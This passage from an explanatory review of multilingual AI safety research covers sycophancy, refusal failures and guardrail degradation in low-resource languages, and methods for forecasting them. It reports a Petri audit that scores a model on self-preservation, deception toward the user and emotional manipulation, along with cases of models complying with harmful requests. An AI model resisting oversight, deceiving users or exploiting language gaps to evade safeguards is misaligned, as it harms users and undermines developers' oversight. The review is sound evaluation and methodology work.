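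By contrast, a smaller study by Thoresen and Smart (2026), *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found consistently higher hallucination rates in the lower-resource languages, especially Icelandic. In the smallest model, up to 60% of answers contained at least one hallucination. Four languages are too few to settle the question, but given the disagreement, the lack of correlation in the larger study may depend on its questions and its detector.

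### Agreeing with the user

A model can also give a false answer because the user seems to want it, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in 38 languages on 33 topics, from diet to illegal activities. In one prompt, a user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks the model to agree that taxation is theft.

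The researchers prepared two replies, one that agreed with the user and one that did not, instead of having the models write their own. They calculated the average log-probability per token that a model gave each reply, and counted the model as sycophantic if the agreeing reply scored higher. The last group in the table is Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are nearly absent from the usual instruction-tuning data.

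| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 nearly absent languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Sarvam-M, which specializes in Indian languages, was no more sycophantic in the low-resource group, where 11 of the 14 languages are South Asian. Shah and colleagues attribute this largely to the model's tokenizer, which splits Indian scripts into fewer pieces, and call the result causal evidence. But Sarvam-M also had more training data in those languages, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

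The gap between high-resource and nearly absent languages was almost the same on every kind of topic, although the researchers had expected safety training to give extra protection on dangerous ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones. The rates themselves can still differ between topics. For example, a model that agreed with 10% of dangerous prompts and 30% of neutral ones in English, then 30% and 50% in Lao, would have a gap of 20 points on both.

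Random choice may explain much of the result. A model that could not read Lao would prefer each reply about half the time, whatever the topic. Most of the rates in the nearly absent languages are between 39% and 57%, so the models may have been unable to tell agreement from disagreement. This would still be a safety problem, because the models no longer prefer the better reply, but it is a different problem from a model understanding a dangerous plan and endorsing it.

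On safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, several models scored the agreeing reply higher more than 70% of the time. Chance alone does not explain this, but the scoring method might. In the published examples, the agreeing reply repeats more of the user's words. Once a model starts to copy a word that its tokenizer has split into many pieces, the remaining pieces are easy to predict, which raises the average probability per token. The agreeing reply could therefore score higher in languages whose words are split into many pieces, even if the model did not capture its meaning. Scoring agreeing and disagreeing replies that repeat equal amounts of the prompt would test this.

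### Scheming scores in six languages

Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's or user's while appearing to cooperate. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B for it using Petri, an automated auditing tool. In Petri, one model holds a long conversation with the model under test to draw out bad behavior, and a judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 in several categories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conducted the conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the instructions and judged the results.

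| Category | Chinese | English | Spanish | Arabic | Portuguese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | 1.89 | 1.61 | 2.56 | 2.61 | 2.28 | 2.83 |
| Self-preservation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.40 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 4.40 |
| Self-serving bias | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 2.83 | 1.58 | 2.67 |
| Deception toward user | 2.03 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.59 |
| Encouragement of user delusion | 3.11 | 3.61 | 3.22 | 4.06 | 4.17 | 3.33 |
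| Average | 2.06 | 2.08 | 2.63 | 2.64 | 2.65 | 3.16 |

The average was 34.2% higher in the other four languages than in English and Chinese, a difference of 0.7 points on a ten-point scale. The percentage depends partly on the researchers' decision to leave out conversations that scored 1 in every language.

Self-preservation accounts for about half of the difference, and without it the gap falls to 18%. The scores in that category are almost exact multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each average comes from only about five conversations. Arabic scored the minimum, as did English and Chinese. The groups hardly differ in deception toward the user, the category closest to the usual meaning of scheming, since English and Spanish have the same score.

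The link to pretraining coverage is also uncertain. Alibaba has not published how much of Qwen3's pretraining data is in each language, so Truong and colleagues inferred from reports on related Qwen models that English and Chinese dominate. They put Spanish in the lower-resource group, although it is one of the best-covered languages on the web. They did not rank the four lower-resource languages, so the study compares only two groups and cannot show the steady relationship claimed in its title.

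The judge may score the same behavior differently in different languages. Truong and colleagues reviewed ten scored conversations per language and found the scores reasonable, but ten are too few to detect a bias of half a point. Language instructors checked translations only in Chinese and Spanish.

The permutation test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.019, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap about 2% of the time. The test repeatedly shuffles the scores between the two groups and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Truong and colleagues shuffled the 30 scores in the table as if they were independent. They aren't, because coverage is a property of a language, and all five Vietnamese scores share the same language, translator and judge.

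A test of the coverage claim should therefore shuffle whole languages. There are only 15 ways to choose two languages out of six. English and Chinese have the two lowest averages, so the real grouping is the most extreme of the 15, and the p-value is 1/15, or about 0.067. With this split, no result could fall below the usual 0.05 threshold. A stronger test would need more languages and a model with published language shares. Truong and colleagues considered such models, but most could not process enough text at once for Petri's long conversations.

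## Testing whether coverage predicts failure

Most of the evidence linking coverage to safety failures consists of correlations found after testing. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a consistent body of work in which models fail more often in languages with fewer resources. In these studies, researchers test a model in several languages and then check whether its failures correlate with resource level. Because they have already seen the results, they can easily choose the grouping of languages that shows the clearest trend. A prediction is made before the test and can turn out wrong, such as a prediction that a new model will refuse fewer than 60% of harmful requests in Hausa.

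Even a real trend may have a cause other than coverage. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) observes that translating a whole request changes its language, its resource level and all of its wording at once.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test holds back whole languages, subjects or models, depending on what the forecast is for. Suppose a predictor learns from a random 80% of a model's answers in ten languages and then predicts the other 20%. The 80% includes hundreds of Swahili answers, so the predictor can learn the Swahili failure rate directly, without any coverage data. To test how well it would predict failures in a new language, researchers have to remove every Swahili answer from the data it learns from.

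The test also needs simple baselines. For a new language, one baseline is the model's average failure rate in the languages already tested. For a new model, one is an older model's results in the same language. If web share correctly predicts seven of the ten weakest languages but last year's results predict eight, a tester should use last year's results.

Finally, the test needs enough languages. If a coverage sign has a correlation of 0.6 with failure rates in ten languages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, which includes zero. With 30 languages it runs from 0.31 to 0.79. Both intervals are calculated as if the languages were independent. Closely related languages add less information, because a model that handles Zulu badly will probably handle Xhosa badly too.

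Individual pairs of languages can go against the trend. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Turkish has more web text than Bengali, so a tester who relied on web share and had time for only one of the two would have chosen Bengali, where the model was safer.

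### How little five languages establish

In May 2026, a Somali researcher in Mogadishu published a pilot study, *The Cliff Below Which Safety Training Vanishes*, that reported an unusually strong correlation. The researcher scored five languages on a resource index, which averages the amount of public web text, tokens per word and coverage in major benchmarks, then tested Llama 3 8B on the same 15 harmful requests from AdvBench in each language.

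| Language | Resource index | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 15 of 15 |
| French | 0.62 | 15 of 15 |
| Arabic | −0.18 | 14 of 15 |
| Swahili | −0.40 | 7 of 15 |
| Somali | −1.02 | 0 of 15 |

The rank correlation between the index and the refusal rate is 0.97, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. It is below 1 because English and French tie.

Five languages can be ranked in 120 orders, and because of the tie, two of those orders fit the refusal rates equally well. An index unrelated to safety would therefore do this well by chance 2 times in 120, or 1.7% of the time. Counting equally strong correlations in the opposite direction doubles that to 3.3%. The pilot reports a p-value of 0.005, which matches a standard approximation that is unreliable with only five points.

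Many properties of a language could serve as an index, so a chance of 1.7% is weaker evidence than it may sound. Someone who tried 20 unrelated properties would have about a 29% chance of finding at least one that fits this well in the same direction. The pilot's index is a better candidate than a random property because it combines three sensible measures, but five languages are too few to show which of the three matters.

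They also cannot support the "cliff" in the title, a level of training-data exposure below which safety collapses. With 7 refusals out of 15, the true refusal rate in Swahili could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 73%, which is consistent with either a gradual decline or a sudden drop. The researcher considers the Swahili translations the weakest part of the study.

The model complied with only five of the 15 Somali requests. Those five contained words borrowed from English, such as "kombiyuutar" for "computer". The model misunderstood the other ten, and in one case described a request to spread false news as an attempt to communicate in a fictional language.

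The researcher plans to add two more model families and at least five languages, including Hausa and Yoruba. Publishing a predicted refusal rate for each new language before running the tests would make the follow-up a real test of the index.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

Zhang and colleagues ran a far larger study in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They gave the 315 MultiJail requests, each in ten languages, to 61 model configurations and collected ten answers to each version, about 1.9 million in total. The configurations come from 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each run at up to four randomness settings. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and two human evaluators agreed with its safe-or-unsafe labels on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300.

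A plain failure rate mixes several causes, since a model may fail because it is weak, because the request is hard to handle safely or because of the language. To separate them, the researchers used item response theory, which test designers developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Their formula for the chance of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

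The function σ turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 2 into 88% and −2 into 12%.

| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general robustness | Model |
| δ | The change in the model's robustness in this language | Model and language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Request |
| γ | The general difficulty of the language | Language |
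| τ | The extra difficulty of this request in this language | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. For a model with θ = 2 and a request with β = 0 and α = 1, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.2 in Bengali, the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If the request also has a τ of 2.5 in Bengali, perhaps because of a bad translation, the chance falls to σ(−1), or 27%.

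Many combinations of these values would fit the data equally well. For example, raising γ for Bengali by 1 and lowering every Bengali τ by 1 would not change any predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and kept τ close to zero for them. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls the remaining τ values towards zero unless the data strongly support a gap.

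The request-specific gaps give some support to the idea that coverage predicts failure. After allowing for the general effect of the language, 44% of the remaining requests were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. But a request's gap was almost uncorrelated (0.011) with how many more tokens its translation needed than the English version. Token counts might still help to compare whole languages, but a tester could not have used them to identify the riskier requests.

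### Models that fail most in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed more often in English than in any other language, which is the strongest evidence against a general rule that less text means more failures. They consisted of all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Configurations of the same model tend to behave alike, so counting models is more informative. At standard settings, 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English.

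Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the difference came from versions that answer without a separate reasoning step, which failed 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker because its overall failure rate was only about 3%, so which language comes last depends on small differences.

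Grok may have looked safer in Bengali because it did not understand the requests. Zhang and colleagues had another model check for this and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's answers in the three low-resource languages, with the highest rate in Javanese (4.0%). Removing those answers raised the failure rates by less than one point. The check could miss partial misreadings, because it counted any answer that engaged with the content as a sign of understanding. Still, misreadings would have to be common to explain a gap of six points or more.

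Smaller models can show the same pattern because they don't understand the requests. The four smallest models that Nawal and colleagues tested often misunderstood requests in lower-resource languages. Their average harm score was 64.3% in English and 52.7% in those languages.

Translation quality explained little of the variation in τ. Automatic measures of it accounted for only about 1%, and native speakers' ratings of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali had an even weaker relationship with τ. A few serious translation errors did create some of the largest gaps. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming up a car, and its τ was 8.2. Native speakers also found cultural or conceptual mismatches in 12 of 30 well-translated requests with very high τ values. Some referred to US institutions such as the FBI and may have seemed less threatening elsewhere.

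Whether a model fails most in English also depends on the requests. On XSafety, another multilingual set, 22 of 53 configurations again failed most in English, but not the same 22. This group had eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports a similar inconsistency for Gemma 4 31B. Translating harmful requests lowered their success rate from 6.5% to 4.2% on one set and raised it from 0.8% to 3.2% on another.

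The trend is also weak for models that carry out tasks over several turns. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested three such models in seven languages. Listing the two languages in which each model was most harmful gives six entries, and only one of them was Urdu or Telugu, the two languages with the fewest resources. Random choice would have given between one and two on average.

Zhang and colleagues do not know why some models fail most in English. They suggest that companies may have trained for different balances of helpfulness and safety. Grok was least safe in English, but a forecaster who assumed that less training text always means more failures would have ranked English as its safest language.

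### Predicting answers in an unseen language

Zhang and colleagues also tested their formula on data not used to fit it. They held out each language in turn, then each model family, and finally a random fifth of the data. The table gives the average AUC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a safe answer and an unsafe one in the correct order.

| Predictor | Unseen language | Unseen model family | Random fifth |
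|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate for the language | 0.500 | 0.541 | 0.529 |
| Average rate for the model | 0.701 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| Average rate for the model in that language | 0.500 | 0.541 | 0.711 |
| Average rate for the request in that language | 0.500 | 0.863 | 0.894 |
| Formula without τ | 0.875 | 0.807 | 0.887 |
| Full formula | 0.875 | 0.834 | 0.939 |

The formula reaches an AUC of 0.875 for an unseen language without a web share, token count or any other coverage data for that language, so the result doesn't show that coverage can forecast failure. It also has no answers in that language from which to estimate γ, δ or τ. It predicts only from each model's robustness and each request's difficulty, as estimated from the other nine languages, so including τ makes no difference.

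The score ranks combinations of model and request within the new language, so it also does not measure whether the formula can identify weak languages. A tester would learn that a fragile model will probably fail on a hard request in Thai, but not whether Thai is riskier than Korean.

To be useful for predicting individual answers, a coverage sign therefore has to improve on 0.875. Simpler methods might already match that figure. The researchers did not try predicting from a request's average rate in the other nine languages, or from the same model's rate on the same request in those languages, though both would be easy to calculate.

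For an unseen family of models, a simple lookup scored 0.863 and the formula scored 0.834. The lookup uses the share of models from the other four families that answered the same request safely in the same language. A company with a new model could build this lookup from its competitors' published results, without knowing anything about training data.

The random split also limits how much any coverage sign could add in this dataset. Ranking languages by their actual average failure rates gave an AUC of 0.529, and no sign that assigns one score to each language could do better, because that ranking is the best possible one. A sign that gave each model a separate score in each language could reach at most about 0.711, barely above the 0.701 from the model's overall average.

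Those limits are so low because failures were fairly rare in all ten languages and the worst languages differed from model to model. Language would have predicted failure much better for GPT-4 in 2023, when it gave harmful answers to 1% of AdvBench requests in English and 53% in Zulu. Language alone would have given an AUC of about 0.83 across those two languages.

A better test would measure how well a coverage sign predicts failure rates, rather than how well it ranks answers. Suppose the formula predicts 90% safe answers in a new language, the formula plus web share predicts 75%, and the true rate is 70%. Adding web share cuts the error from 20 points to 5, even if the ranking of answers within the language doesn't change. Repeating this for many held-out languages would show whether the improvement is reliable.

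### The same training data, different failures

Coverage may predict how often a model fails better than it predicts which requests the model fails on. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, varying only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

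The researchers measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 adversarial requests and correlated the results between models. Two models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984. The average was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, 0.779, for models pretrained on different data. Even someone with a complete copy of the pretraining data could not have known which of these requests a model from a particular run would fail to refuse.

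The overall failure rate depended more on the data. The choice of dataset accounted for 49% of its variation between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training examples for 19%. The 49% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%.

These results come from models with one billion parameters or fewer, and Chang and colleagues did not relate failures to the amount of text on any subject. Having almost no Igbo in a dataset might have a larger and more consistent effect than the differences between these 25 datasets.

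### Predicting accuracy without labels

Research on distribution shift offers ways to predict a model's accuracy on new data without labeling that data. Much of it builds on a pattern reported in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which plotted many image classifiers' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on unfamiliar data and found that the points fell close to a line. Someone who knows the line can estimate a new model's accuracy on the unfamiliar data from its accuracy on the familiar data. But fitting the line requires labeled examples of both kinds of data, and the pattern was weaker for some artificially distorted images and for one set of tissue samples.

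Published safety results allow a rough check of whether refusals follow a similar line. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, 14 models' English scores correlate at about 0.97 with their average scores in the three other languages, so a tester could have predicted those averages well from English alone. Grok 4.3 scored the same on both, even though the Grok family had the largest English reversal in Zhang's study.

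The relationship is much weaker in *How I Aligned Your Model*, which covers up to 60 languages. Across its eight main models, the correlation between the success of attacks in English and in translation is about 0.34 on one set of requests and 0.59 on the other. The English score may predict well only for languages that developers have also covered in safety training. However, the wider range of scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* also makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

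*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) removes the need for labels on the new data. It uses agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which anyone can measure without knowing the right one. In the neural networks it studied, agreement and accuracy followed nearly the same line. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of familiar inputs and 75% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 60%. The line through these points is:

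new = 1.5 × familiar − 60

A model with 86% accuracy on familiar data should then have about 69% on new data. Researchers usually rescale the percentages before fitting the line. They can also check the method by seeing whether the agreement figures fall on a line.

The method needs models that make different mistakes. Fine-tuned language models often start from the same pretrained weights, which can make their mistakes too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the method could still work with a carefully chosen group of models, such as models pretrained on different datasets and fine-tuned for the same task.

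A third method, from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), predicts a model's error rate from its confidence. It sets a confidence threshold on labeled data so that the share of answers below the threshold equals the error rate. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 English questions wrong, the threshold is the confidence level that 100 of its answers fall below. If 250 of 1,000 Swahili answers fall below the same threshold, the predicted error rate in Swahili is 25%.

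This prediction fails if the relationship between confidence and accuracy changes between languages. The right threshold for Swahili may differ from the English one, and finding it requires labeled Swahili answers. Du and colleagues found that, outside English, the confidence of decision models fell only about half as much as their accuracy. A threshold set in English would therefore tend to predict too few errors in the languages where accuracy fell most.

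No published study appears to have tested agreement or thresholded confidence on refusals. Agreement could be especially misleading for refusals. If no company has trained its model to refuse in Igbo, all the models may comply with the same harmful requests. They would agree almost perfectly, and the method would predict that they are safe.

Labels are also less of an obstacle for refusals than for factual questions, because testers already know the right response to a clearly harmful request. Getting a good Igbo version of the request and judging the answer are harder, and these methods still need the Igbo version. They are more promising for predicting false statements, because checking thousands of Igbo answers would take experts who may be hard to find.

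### Predicting where safety training will carry over

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tried to forecast safety across languages more directly in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained models to avoid toxic text, such as insults and threats, using 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations in English. They then gave the models the beginnings of toxic passages in 17 languages and had them continue each one 25 times. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the average chance across languages that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

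The training carried over better to some languages than to others, and the researchers looked for a measure that could predict this. They chose sentence retrieval, which tests whether a model represents a sentence and its translation in a similar way:

1. Take 200 sentences in English and their translations into another language.
2. Run them all through the model and record its activations at each layer.
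3. For each translated sentence, find the English sentence with the most similar activations.
4. Count how often this is the correct one, and average the result over the layers.

Across languages, retrieval accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage drop in toxicity. Spanish, Dutch and other languages closely related to English scored highest on both measures. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. This is consistent with the idea that languages with little pretraining text are poorly aligned with English, so training in English affects them less.

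Li and colleagues conclude that sentence retrieval can predict how well the training carries over, but they did not test this prediction on held-out languages. A correlation of 0.73 leaves about 47% of the variation unexplained. Much of the trend could come from the Romance and Germanic languages clustering apart from the rest, in which case retrieval might not help rank Hindi against Korean. Their toxicity detector worked only in high-resource and medium-resource languages, so nobody knows whether the relationship holds for Igbo or Kamba.

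Toxic continuations also differ from harmful requests, so a measure that predicts failures on one may not predict failures on the other. Li and colleagues note that their training against toxic continuations carried over well, whereas earlier studies found that safety training against malicious instructions carried over poorly.

A later study, *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025), found that similar training carried over better between languages with similar scripts and larger shares of the pretraining data. These are also after-the-fact correlations. European languages tend to have both advantages, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

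Sentence retrieval would still be a good candidate for a real forecast, because researchers can calculate it before safety training begins. They could fit a line to the 17 languages, measure retrieval accuracy in ten new ones, and publish the expected drop in toxicity for each before training the model and measuring the actual drop. Like other scores based on activations, retrieval requires access to the model's internals, but nobody has to judge the model's answers.

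### Choosing which languages to test

An imperfect prediction can still be useful when testing is expensive. Even the joint exercise led by Singapore, which the Frontier Model Forum describes, covered only ten languages. Suppose a developer supports 100 languages, its model's safety behavior is weak in 30 of them, and it can afford to test 20.

| Method of choosing 20 languages | Weak languages found | Weak languages missed | Share of untested languages that are weak |
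|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6 on average | 24 | 30% |
| A sign that is right for 60% of its top 20 | 12 | 18 | 22.5% |
| A perfect sign | 20 | 10 | 12.5% |

The imperfect sign doubles the number of weak languages found with the same amount of testing. But it misses 18 of the 30 weak languages, and the 80 untested languages are only slightly safer than average. A developer who treated those 80 as safe would be wrong about more than one in five.

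The developer should also compare the 12 weak languages with the number it could find using older results. If testing the previous model's 20 worst languages would find 13 weak ones, the coverage sign adds nothing on its own. It might still help with languages that nobody has tested.

The missed languages are unlikely to be random. A tester who always picks the languages with the smallest share of web text will keep skipping languages with plenty of it, even those the developer has neglected in safety training. The tester would also never choose English, the weakest language for six of the 16 models in Zhang's study.

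Using a few of the tests on randomly chosen languages would help reveal such blind spots. Suppose the developer uses the sign to choose 15 languages and picks five more at random from the other 85. If the sign is still right 60% of the time, nine of the 15 will be weak. The other 85 include 21 weak languages, so the five random tests should find about one more. The developer finds about ten weak languages instead of 12, but learns something about the languages the sign would have skipped. Five tests give only a rough estimate, but repeating this with each new model would gradually show how often the sign misses a weak language.
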